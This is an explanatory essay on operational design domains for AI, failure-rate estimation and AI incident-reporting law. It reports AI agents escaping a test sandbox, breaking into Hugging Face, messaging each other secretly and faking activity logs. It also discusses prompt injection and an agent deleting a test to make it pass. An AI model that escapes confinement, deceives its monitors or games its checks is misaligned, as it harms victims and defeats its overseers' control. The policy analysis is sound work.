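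Wiesbrock's remedy is to keep splitting the conditions until the failure rate is probably uniform within each one. He concedes that hardly anyone has the resources to do this systematically. Ten yes-or-no attributes give 1,024 combinations, so 10 million miles would average fewer than 10,000 miles per combination.

Some conditions need their own limit because a system can have an acceptable average failure rate and still fail too often in one of them. In another of Wiesbrock's examples, a system that detects people on railway tracks must miss no more than one person in 100 million. It misses one in 10 billion people with light skin and two in 100 million with dark skin. If the two groups are equally large, the system roughly meets the requirement on average, but people with dark skin face twice the permitted risk.

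### Conditions nobody has tested

To reweight a record, an analyst multiplies the events in each condition by that condition's share of use divided by its share of the test. In the fleet example, each downtown event counts 0.5/0.1 = 5 times, and each daytime event counts 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 times. Reweighting doesn't work for a condition that nobody tested, because its share of the test is zero and the division is undefined.

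Suppose the fleet in the 90/10 mix expands to a colder region, where 5% of its driving will be in snow. Its new rate will be

0.95 × 1.4 + 0.05 × r = 1.33 + 0.05r

where r is the unknown rate in snow. If r is 2, the overall rate will be 1.43. If r is 100, it will be 6.33. The existing data come entirely from roads without snow, so no rearrangement of them can reveal which figure is closer. The company may argue that snow resembles heavy rain, but that is an engineering judgement, and the confidence interval around the old rate doesn't include the chance that it is wrong.

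A short test can't rule out a high event rate in snow. If the cars drive 100,000 miles in snow without an event, the zero-event rule (three divided by the miles) gives an upper limit of 30 events per million miles. At 5% of miles, snow could still add 1.5 events per million miles to the overall rate, more than all other driving combined. The company can keep testing until the limit is tolerable, or exclude snow from the ODD and keep the cars parked when it snows.

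### Operating domains for general AI

In March 2023, Khlaaf's *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, written for the security company Trail of Bits, proposed extending operational design domains (ODDs) to general AI systems. Khlaaf argued that evaluating the safety of models such as GPT-3 and Bard was intractable without a defined domain, because they have too many possible applications. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no procedure for certifying vehicles in general. By analogy, a general model would need a separate risk assessment for each intended use.

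Khlaaf describes a domain in five categories:

- the application, such as health, law or finance
- the people involved, including users, supervisors and those whose data the system processes
- the "vector", meaning the component or interface through which a hazard arises
- protected characteristics, such as race or disability
- the assets at risk, such as data or money

Assessors work through combinations of operating conditions and list what could go wrong. One entry describes a skin-cancer classifier that might miss cancer in a patient who isn't white because its training data contained too few images of darker skin.

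The method produces a list of hazards but no failure rates. Assessors rate each hazard by severity and likelihood, and Khlaaf leaves determining the likelihood to other research. Khlaaf also objects to measuring software safety as if failures were random. A hardware component may wear out by chance, but a design fault in software causes a failure whenever the situation that triggers it arises. The failure rate then depends on how often users create that situation, which makes the mix of use even more important.

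For a narrow system, engineers can state the conditions as a few numbers. In *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026) at the train maker Alstom say they believe all AI applications would benefit from the practice developed for driving. They cite a model that checks photographs of welds for defects. The model's domain covers a brightness range, rotation of up to 30 degrees either way, and displacement of up to 5 millimetres.

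Experts can't always list the limits of a more complicated system in advance. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive them from recorded operation and test the method on synthetic data and an aviation example. They treat each recorded set of conditions, such as an aircraft's altitude and speed, as a point. Around each point they place a bell-shaped function, which gives nearby conditions a score close to 1 and distant ones a score close to 0. They then combine the scores from all N points:

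α = 1 − (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) … (1 − α_N)

If two points each give a new set of conditions a score of 0.5 and the others give it 0, the combined score is 0.75. Conditions belong to the domain if their combined score reaches a chosen threshold. When a case known to be outside the domain scores too high, the method narrows the scoring functions that contribute most until the score is low enough. A simpler method, drawing the smallest convex shape around all the points, could enclose combinations of conditions in which the system was never meant to work.

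How often a condition recurs in the recordings doesn't affect this boundary, so the method of Christensen and colleagues can't supply the shares for the mixture formula. Wiesbrock's method supplies them, starting from a list of attributes, such as rain, and how often each occurs. The modeller then describes how the attributes depend on one another. For example, lightning often comes with storms. An algorithm calculates the probability of each combination, and testers can use these probabilities to draw representative test cases or reweight old results.

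Wiesbrock demonstrates this for automatic trains. For a general AI system, the frequencies would have to come from records of what people ask it to do, and companies rarely publish these records. Instructions in ordinary language are also much harder to sort into classes than rainfall or track curvature.

### Making the domain part of a contract

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes building the operational design domain (ODD) into the software that controls an agent. It uses assume-guarantee contracts, under which a component meets a stated guarantee with at least a certain probability if a stated assumption holds. The architecture has three layers, and each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption. One layer checks the agent's plan against the user's instructions and the applicable rules,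 a second checks whether current conditions are inside the ODD, and a third monitors the agent's actions as it carries them out.

Their example is a care robot that has to visit three rooms. The second layer blocks one visit because a clinical procedure is under way in that room, and it lets the robot use a poorly lit corridor at reduced speed. This layer determines whether the robot may act at all, its autonomy level, the tools and actions it may use, and how long it may continue before a checkpoint.

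If the three layers meet their guarantees with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the probability that all three do so is at least p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2. With 99% for each, that is at least 97%, even if the layers tend to fail together. Estimating these probabilities is difficult because each step an agent takes depends on earlier ones, so statistical methods that assume independent trials don't apply directly. Replacing the underlying model also means estimating the probabilities again. Bensalem and colleagues list these estimates among the open problems in their position paper.

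### A specification for a coding agent

A company that runs a web shop might write the following domain for an agent that fixes bugs in its code.

| Condition | Inside the domain | Outside the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Task types | Bug fixes and new tests, in code that already has automated tests | Database changes, payment code, login code |
| Tools | Code editor, test runner, search within the project | Email, web browser, cloud administration |
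| Permissions | Read the project's code; write to a separate copy | Change the live shop, delete data, read passwords or customer records |
| Network access | One approved server for software packages | All other connections |
| Users | The company's own trained engineers | Customers, contractors, other agents |
| Supervision | An engineer reviews every change before release and checks in every 30 minutes | Unreviewed releases, longer unattended runs |
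| Safeguards | Isolated machine, command filter and action log all working | Any of them switched off |
| Model version | The tested model, harness and settings | Any update until the company has tested it |

Some limits are conditional, as with motorways in the rain. For example, the company could require an engineer to approve the plan before the agent makes a bug fix that affects more than ten files. When the agent reaches a limit, the surrounding software blocks the action, saves the work and calls an engineer, the equivalent of a minimal risk manoeuvre. Stopping is harmless while the agent works on a separate copy of the code, but stopping halfway through a change to a live database could leave the shop unable to take orders, which is a good reason to exclude such tasks.

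The company still has to record how its engineers use the agent. Suppose reviewers find serious defects in 2 of every 1,000 simple fixes and in 30 of every 1,000 fixes that involve several parts of the program. If 95% of the tasks are simple, the overall rate is 3.4 per 1,000. Once the engineers trust the agent, they may give it harder work. If the harder fixes grow to 30% of its tasks, the rate rises to 10.4 per 1,000, although every task is still inside the domain and the agent is no worse than before.

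### Whether a general system has a domain

One could object that a limited domain makes no sense for a system meant to be general. The published version of ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles*, describes the operational design domain (ODD) of a Level 5 car as "unlimited". Similarly, the developer of a general model offers it for writing, programming, medical questions and much else, and can't list everything people will ask of it.

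Khlaaf's reason for separate assessments is that people always use a model in a particular deployment, with certain tools, permissions and users. This reasoning works well for the coding agent because the company controls the agent's network connection and permissions, so it can enforce most of the conditions in the table with ordinary software.

The operator of a public chatbot can declare that it is for homework help only, but people will type whatever they like. The operator then needs a filter to block other requests, and the filter will make mistakes. Suppose 10% of requests are outside the homework domain and the filter stops 95% of those, without blocking any legitimate ones. Only about one in 180 accepted requests is then outside the domain. If the chatbot fails once in 10,000 requests inside the domain and 100 times as often outside it, its failure rate across all accepted requests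 is still 55% higher than its rate inside the domain. A test that uses only homework questions would not detect this increase.

Separate assessments also shift work from the model's developer to the businesses that deploy it, many of which can't afford large tests. The developer could publish failure rates for different types of task, and each business could weight them by its own mix of tasks. A single failure rate for the whole model would be of little help, because no one mix represents all of its deployments.

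### What a declared domain can't keep out

Attackers look for the conditions in which an AI system performs worst, whereas the weather a car encounters doesn't depend on the car's weaknesses. A flaw that affects one in a million ordinary requests adds almost nothing to the measured failure rate. Once somebody discovers it and shares the wording that triggers it, thousands of people can cause the same failure on purpose. The share of requests that use this wording then depends on what attackers know, so past frequencies are a poor guide to it.

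Khlaaf defines safety as preventing a system from harming its surroundings, and security as protecting the system from hostile people and conditions. An attack can also lead to harm, so Khlaaf recommends including security in the broader safety assessment.

Restricting access to trusted users doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker can hide instructions in a bug report or software package that the coding agent reads while working for an authorised engineer. This attack, called prompt injection, can happen even when the deployment meets every condition in the table. The limits on permissions and network access are still useful because they reduce the damage a successful attack can do.

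Honest users can also give the agent tasks that nobody foresaw. An engineer might ask it to correct how the shop displays a discount, without realising that another program uses the same code to calculate what customers pay. The task looks like an ordinary bug fix in tested code, but it changes the prices. Monitoring software can check only the conditions someone thought to include. Methods for detecting data drift, a change in the inputs since training, can flag some unfamiliar cases. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues warn that responding to drift is harder than detecting it, because retraining the model may also require a slow and costly revision of its ODD.

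An agent can also create new conditions itself. Bensalem and colleagues point out that a language model may produce a kind of plan it never produced in testing, even if its surroundings stay the same. A coding agent asked to make a failing test pass might repair the program, delete the test, or write a second program that gets around it. The company therefore needs to monitor what the agent does as well as what people ask it to do. If blocked or unfamiliar actions become more common, the company should stop relying on the old failure rate until it has tested the agent again.

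## What the law counts as an AI incident

When an AI agent does something outside its declared domain, the company that runs it usually finds out first. Whether the company has to tell anyone depends on the reporting trigger, the legal condition that requires a report. NHTSA based its trigger for cars on a physical impact, which witnesses can see and sensors can record. A general AI system can do harm in many other ways, such as giving bad medical advice or attacking other computers, and lawmakers must decide which of these harms developers have to report. Their definitions differ on whether harm must already have occurred, how severe it must be, and how closely the AI system must be connected with it.

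### Harm, severity and cause

The OECD offers its definition of an AI incident as a common benchmark for governments. It covers any event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*). The harm may be to health, property, communities, the environment, critical infrastructure or legally protected rights, and it doesn't have to be severe. If an event could plausibly have led to such harm but didn't, the OECD calls it a hazard.

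The AI Incident Database, a public collection that anyone can submit cases to, covers events of "harm or near harm". The harm may be only alleged, and the AI system need only be "implicated". This loose wording suits a collection that imposes no duties, because its editors can record a case before anyone has established the cause.

The EU AI Act attaches duties to a narrower category, serious incidents. Article 3(49) excludes near misses, because it requires that an AI system has led, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four outcomes: a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

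Three American states use another term, "critical safety incident". California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define it identically, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). An earlier version of New York's act set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, before the state adopted California's wording.

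Suppose a chatbot tells a patient to take ten times the right dose of a medicine. The table shows how each definition would treat three possible outcomes.

| Outcome | OECD | AI Incident Database | EU serious incident | Critical safety incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patient spots the mistake | Hazard | Yes, as near harm | No | No |
| The patient is sick for a day | Incident | Yes | Probably not | No |
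| The patient dies | Incident | Yes | Yes | No |

The state laws deal with catastrophes. They leave out even the death, because it is far below their threshold for mass harm and nobody has lost control of the model in any ordinary sense. The reports they require therefore won't show how often chatbots give dangerous medical advice.

The table assumes that everyone agrees what caused the patient's illness. The EU's phrase "directly or indirectly" covers cases where a human made the final decision. The European Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 includes the case of a doctor who makes a wrong diagnosis because an AI system misread a scan. A cause is much harder to establish when someone's mental health declines over months of conversations with a chatbot. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) argues that, for any single conversation, nobody can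 say whether the harm would have happened without it.

They also doubt that developers can apply the EU's clause on fundamental rights. A developer would have to list every relevant obligation in EU law, work out what would breach each one, and then find signs of a breach in its own data. An engineer reading a conversation log can see a model's answer, but not whether it infringed someone's rights.

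Whether a company has to report also depends on the type of system. Article 73 of the EU act applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. They have two days to report a serious disruption of infrastructure, ten to report a death and fifteen to report other serious incidents. In 2026 the EU postponed its main rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, so Article 73 will probably have little practical effect before then. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. These developers can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply. The code adds detail, including a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches.

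### California's four categories

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
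2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. A fall in a company's share price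 doesn't count as property damage.

Late amendments to the bill limited some categories to events that had caused harm. The act's whistleblower protections use a slightly wider definition, which also covers a theft of weights that damages only property. Gomez and colleagues quote the wider definition when they criticise the reporting rule. Under the rule itself, a developer whose weights are stolen has nothing to report in the first category until somebody is hurt, possibly long afterwards and in another country.

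The developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report needs to include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description in plain language, and whether the event involved internal use of the model. A developer that later learns more may amend its report but doesn't have to.

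The Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but the act sets no penalty if they don't.

The reports are confidential and exempt from California's public records law, though the state may share them with its legislature, the governor, other agencies and the federal government. The public will get an annual summary of anonymised and aggregated information. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in its list of required reports, gives 1 January 2027 as the first due date. Few companies train models of this size, so a useful summary will be hard to write. If the state receives two reports in a year, readers will learn almost nothing from the number alone, but describing the events may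 reveal which companies were involved.

Members of the public can also report incidents through a confidential portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The office must review reports from developers, but it can choose whether to review reports from the public.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Hugging Face had detected and stopped the activity itself, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own agents were responsible. They ran on two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, and OpenAI had been testing how well they could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off some safeguards and confined the agents to an environment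 that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face to obtain information that would help them pass the test, apparently without any human telling them to.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published an outside investigation in late August. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI let the investigators examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced his own investigation, and in November he sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch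 to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

Arnold and Llerena went through SB 53's categories in July, soon after OpenAI's disclosure. The first and third don't apply because nobody had been hurt. OpenAI had lost control of its agents by most people's understanding of the phrase, but the law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. The agents had arguably done two of the three things listed under the second category, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful oversight and evading their developer's control. But that category also requires either a billion dollars in damage or more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, and the financial damage was limited.

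The remaining category, the fourth, applies only if every condition is met. The first condition is that the agents used deception against OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena thought that trying to pass a test with stolen information might qualify, but that the agents might simply have used every means available. In July, nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's report later found that they had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Falsifying logs is a direct way to subvert monitoring, so this condition now looks much easier to meet than it did in July.

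The event must also have happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour. This exception is narrower than Mission Local suggests when it describes the law as covering incidents "outside of an evaluation". OpenAI's test was designed to measure how well the agents could attack a prepared target, not whether they would deceive OpenAI or attack a real company, so the exception probably doesn't apply.

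Arnold and Llerena think the remaining condition, that the event demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet. Autonomous hacking skills make a catastrophe more conceivable, but so do most improvements in AI, and a break-in that injured nobody is far less serious than one that kills 50 people. However, the condition could mean either that the event itself made a catastrophe more likely or that it revealed a danger greater than people had thought. The second reading makes the case for reporting considerably stronger, because few people expected hundreds of agents in a closed test to attack an outside company together.

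California concluded that the event wasn't reportable. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that it "did not meet the threshold". He spoke before METR and Redwood published their findings, so he may not have known about the falsified logs. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That fairly describes the three categories that require harm. Under the fourth, the state's conclusion was defensible in early August but is harder to defend now that the findings are public.

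If the event qualified, and OpenAI discovered its role on the day it disclosed it, the report was due by 5 August. The state would have received a date, a legal argument and a short description, probably less than OpenAI had already told the public. The state knew about the break-in only because Hugging Face noticed the intruders and said so. If the victim had been a small firm with few security staff, OpenAI alone would have decided whether to report, and the definition is loose enough that an honest lawyer could have advised against it.

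The break-in's status differs under the other definitions. It belongs in the AI Incident Database, and it is an OECD incident if an intrusion counts as harm to the property of the company that suffers it. It is an EU serious incident only if that harm was serious. The EU's code of practice lists cyberattacks among the serious breaches with a five-day reporting deadline. That category fits the break-in better than anything in SB 53, but it's less clear how the code applies to an unreleased model in an internal test.

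Other agents have since turned out to have broken out of tests. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. If developers interpret the law as the state did in August, the first annual summary could include none of these incidents.

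### Reporting before anyone is hurt

Arnold and Llerena's main argument for a lower threshold is that the government learns nothing new from a law limited to mass harm. An AI system that kills more than 50 people will be in the news long before the 15 days are up. The government might not hear about near misses, which are probably much more common. If one escape in 200 ends in disaster, an average of 199 harmless escapes will come before the first disaster, and a law that requires reports only after harm will cover none of them.

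Gomez and colleagues find precedents for earlier reporting in other fields. International aviation rules call for investigating near misses as well as crashes, without assigning blame. In the United States, pilots can also report their own mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them. World Health Organization rules require countries to report even a single case of smallpox, because it may be too late to contain an outbreak once the number of deaths is alarming. AI has no widely adopted system of this kind, according to Sidhu and colleagues.

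A near miss is harder to define for an AI agent than for aircraft, where the distance between two planes can be measured in metres. If a network filter blocks a coding agent from opening a website, the agent may have been trying to escape or may simply have followed an outdated link. A law that counted every blocked attempt would produce mostly useless reports, but limiting it to deliberate escapes would require the developer to determine the agent's intentions.

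The number of such events could also be overwhelming. Suppose a developer's agents perform ten million tasks a day and its monitoring software flags one in 10,000, producing 1,000 alerts a day. If each alert takes the fifteen minutes that NHTSA's analysts spend on most crash reports, the developer needs about 31 people working eight-hour days just to read them. If one alert in 100 is a real event, they will find ten a day. With a higher threshold, the software would produce fewer alerts but miss more events, and automated monitoring already misses many. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

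But the developer would do most of that work, and a careful developer already does it for its own protection. The state would receive reports of the ten real events, or fewer if the law set a minimum level of seriousness. An AI agency with a few analysts could read those reports in an afternoon.

Industry groups objected to the burden of SB 53 even with its high threshold. The Chamber of Progress, a tech industry association, complained that the bill made developers prepare for "hypothetical risks" at the expense of "actual, demonstrable harms", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). That concern was reasonable in September 2025, but it is much less persuasive now that an AI system has broken into another company. A report with four fields also takes little work to write.

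The most serious objection is that a lower threshold could discourage testing. Suppose one developer runs 1,000 demanding tests and finds ten escapes, while another runs 50 and finds none. The first has more to report and looks worse, even if both developers' agents escape equally often. At a rate of one escape in 100 tests, the second developer has a 60% chance of finding none in 50. A developer that wants a clean record can therefore run fewer tests, or easier ones. Carmakers with poor data links also look better because they have less to report.

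Arnold and Llerena suggest setting minimum requirements for testing, so that nobody can avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them, and letting companies submit some information in anonymised and aggregated form. SB 53's exception for evaluations designed to elicit deception also helps, because nobody has to report an incident when a researcher deliberately tempts a model to cheat and succeeds. Extending the exception to all evaluations would go too far, because it would have covered the break-in at Hugging Face.

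Fear of punishment may be harder to remove. OpenAI disclosed its role voluntarily, and four months later the state sued it. Hugging Face deserves an account of what happened and perhaps compensation, and a no-blame investigation needn't prevent either. But if reports become evidence in lawsuits, companies will have their lawyers write them. Keeping the investigation separate from the lawsuit, as aviation does, would protect candour without granting immunity.

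The case for a lower threshold seems stronger overall, provided the first report stays as short as it is today. Collecting a few dozen brief, confidential reports a year is a small burden, and the July break-in shows how much a state can miss without them.

### Proposals to change the trigger

On 22 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, saying it should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). According to Diario TI, the company wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could get past other organisations' security and expose confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

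Such monitoring would make developers more likely to notice an escape, but a duty to monitor does not include a duty to report. If the four categories stayed as they are, a developer could detect and stop a second break-in like the one in July and have no clearer obligation to tell the state than OpenAI had.

Governor Gavin Newsom addressed the trigger more directly in September, when he ordered state agencies to recommend how the law could cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report that Scott Singer led for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, came out on 10 November. It calls on California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It also treats the sorting of incoming reports as an early design choice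 that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years.

The recommendations California released on 18 November would widen the range of reportable incidents and cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. Officials could order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency, and the Office of Emergency Services would have to investigate after each order and record what it learned, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Licensed auditors would test models, and the experts also suggest that the state consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose them. A METR employee had told the state senate that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the developers that let them in.

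None of this has changed the reporting duty so far. The recommendations aren't binding, and legislators could not introduce new bills until 7 December. California enacted two related laws in 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, but they set up a framework for independent verification and a registry of AI auditors. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has promised to move quickly to put "full incident reporting" into law.

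The shorter deadline could make the reports worse. NHTSA lengthened its deadline from one day to five in 2025 because getting reports sooner had brought little benefit. During an attack, a developer should be working to stop it. Arnold and Llerena propose a simple notice first and a full report after the event is over, and 48 hours would be enough for the notice. A shorter deadline also wouldn't speed up detection, because the clock starts only when the developer discovers that it has had a critical safety incident. OpenAI noticed irregular activity in May, but the law doesn't specify how much a company must know before an incident counts as discovered.

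The wider definition matters more than the deadline, and it is difficult to base that definition on "loss of control", a phrase SB 53 already uses without defining. Arnold and Llerena argue that loss of control or deception should be enough to trigger a report, but that neither should be required, because a developer may need a long investigation to establish either one. They would also count events that are unexpected, that show advanced capabilities in areas such as biology or cyberattacks, or that expose failures of safety or security. The July break-in meets all of these descriptions. Arnold and Llerena also want an agency to have the power to revise the list to keep it up to date.

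A definition could also rely on events recorded in logs. For example, a developer might have to report whenever an agent gains unauthorised access to a computer outside the test. Engineers can check that without deciding what the agent intended, much as California's hard-braking rule uses measured deceleration. Such a rule would miss other dangers, including a model that conceals its abilities, so the state would still need a broader category.

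Gomez and colleagues developed fuller criteria for deciding which incidents deserve international attention. Their framework filters out events that AI didn't cause, then escalates three kinds of event whether or not harm has followed: help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of model weights, and a developer losing control of its AI. Smaller incidents with a common cause are assessed together, and near misses have a separate criterion. When Gomez and colleagues tried the framework on ten incidents, five qualified for escalation and two for a lower-level alert. The other three were discarded, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin.

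The researchers chose ten notable incidents for the test, so the results give some idea of what the framework might miss but not of how many trivial events it would escalate. A regulator would want to try it on a few thousand ordinary reports before adopting it.

Gomez and colleagues' point about grouping incidents is persuasive, because SB 53 and the EU act both assess events one at a time. The researchers cite the sexual images that users generated with the chatbot Grok without the subjects' consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. No single image would meet a threshold for catastrophe. EU rules already require banks and other financial firms to combine computer failures that have the same root cause. Those rules use measurable thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients or more than 24 hours of disruption.

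Some harms are not discrete events. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Counting each of them as an incident would require the company to file half a million reports a week, while counting none would leave the problem outside the law. Gomez and colleagues propose setting a tolerance, as banks do for fraud losses, and requiring a report when the rate rises abnormally. If the normal rate were 0.07% and the tolerance 0.10%, a rise to 0.14% would trigger a report, but a doubling of ChatGPT's users at the normal rate would not. Developers would first have to agree on definitions, since OpenAI and Anthropic currently measure different things.

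Better reports would also need more fields. Arnold and Llerena list questions about the July break-in, some of them from the researcher Stephen Casper, that SB 53's four fields can't answer. Sidhu and colleagues recommend preserving logs of an agent's actions and of any changes to its task or permissions. For an incident involving an agent, a report form based on their suggestions might include these fields:

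| Field | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Model, and how it differs from released versions | Whether the public is using a system with the same fault |
| Task, instructions and rewards | Whether the developer had pushed the agent towards the behaviour |
| Tools, permissions and active safeguards | How difficult the escape was |
| Log of the agent's actions | What happened, and in what order |
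| Times of onset, detection and containment | Whether monitoring worked |
| Who detected the event | Whether the developer depends on its victims to find out |
| Earlier events of the same kind | Whether the developer missed a warning |

Some of this information would have to stay confidential, because a log may contain a customer's private data or describe an unfixed weakness. This is less of a problem for internal tests, which usually involve no customers.

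The questions about the July break-in don't include how many comparable runs the developer had done. One escape in 100 runs calls for a very different response from one in ten million, and the developer can easily look up the number of runs. A form that omits the run count would have the same gap as the federal crash reports, which omit miles driven.

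## Estimating harm from public incident databases

Developers' reports under laws such as SB 53 are confidential, so outsiders usually estimate harm from two public collections of news stories, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). Neither records how much people use the systems involved. Mengesha and colleagues have proposed a method for estimating trends in harm anyway, although in their main example the databases contribute almost nothing to the result.

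### Where the entries come from

Volunteers had sent 5,866 submissions to the AI Incident Database by spring 2026, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit articles they happen to come across, though some run keyword searches. Human editors then decide whether each article describes a distinct event, and they file all reports of the same event under one incident number. The database hosts several schemes for classifying incidents, but Sidhu and colleagues found that nobody had applied any of them to every entry. A newer tool classifies entries with a language model but still gets some wrong, according to the AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI incident classification*.

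The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a process that relies on software instead of editors. A service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same happening into events. About 1,000 events a day concern AI. One language model discards events that look irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated. The models then label each article separately, and the event takes the most common label. To avoid duplicates, the software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a language model checks whether the new event belongs with any of them.

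The monitor adds articles to an entry for only four days. News about a chatbot-related death can continue for years, and a lawsuit, a settlement and a verdict may each become a new entry. One entry dated 2 December 2026 concerns a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that Anthropic had reached the year before.

The models also classify warnings as hazards. Of the nine entries that OECD's *AIM* listed for that day, six were hazards, and five of those were warnings from officials or public figures. In one, Elon Musk warned in an interview that AI might wipe out humanity. The software gave this entry the harm type "Physical (death)", so a search for deaths can also return warnings.

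In spring 2026 the OECD monitor held 14,530 entries, of which 9,218 were incidents and 5,312 were hazards. The total reached about 17,048 in mid-September and 19,565 in early December. The monitor therefore added roughly 20 entries a day over the summer and about 33 a day in the autumn.

The OECD notes that incidents have become a smaller share of AI news. The denominator of that share is all news about AI, which grows whenever a company raises money or launches a product, so the share isn't a failure rate. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) similarly tracks the share of coverage each of 14 themes receives, which measures attention.

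The AI Incident Database is much smaller. It added 101 incidents from August to October 2025, based on the incident numbers in *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025). In the three-month periods that followed, it added 108, 109 and 148. Its numbering has since passed 1,780, according to an entry in the database's *Large language model developers*.

Part of the jump to 148 came from the research of one editor, Atherton, who noticed reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election and searched back through the local press. At least 15 of the 148 new entries concern Kosovo, including 14 of the 25 about political influence operations. Without those 15, the number of new entries would have risen by 22% instead of 36% over the previous period. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

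Editors also add events from earlier years. In early 2026 Atherton searched Balkan news sources and found scam videos from 2023 and 2024 that the database had missed. The counts for past years therefore keep rising, and the count for the most recent year is always lower than it will eventually be.

### Which harms reach the news

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and a database entry. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, keep a record and tell somebody who reports it. The report then has to reach the database and fit its definition of an incident. Because the probabilities multiply, a 90% chance of passing each filter would give a dramatic case a 53% chance of ending up in the database, while a 50% chance at each filter would give a quieter case only a 1.6% chance.

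A fatal robotaxi crash easily gets into an incident database built from news reports, because it is sudden, visible and clearly connected with AI. A credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes probably doesn't, especially in a country with little English-language press, because each applicant sees only a rejection and no journalist hears of a pattern. These databases therefore over-represent acute harm to well-resourced people who can speak up for themselves, and miss slow or widely spread harm.

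Deepfakes accounted for 179 of the 346 cases that the AI Incident Database logged in 2025, according to TechRound. But deepfakes often circulate in public, where reporters and fact-checkers can find them, so this doesn't mean that they cause half of all AI harm.

### From a question to a trend

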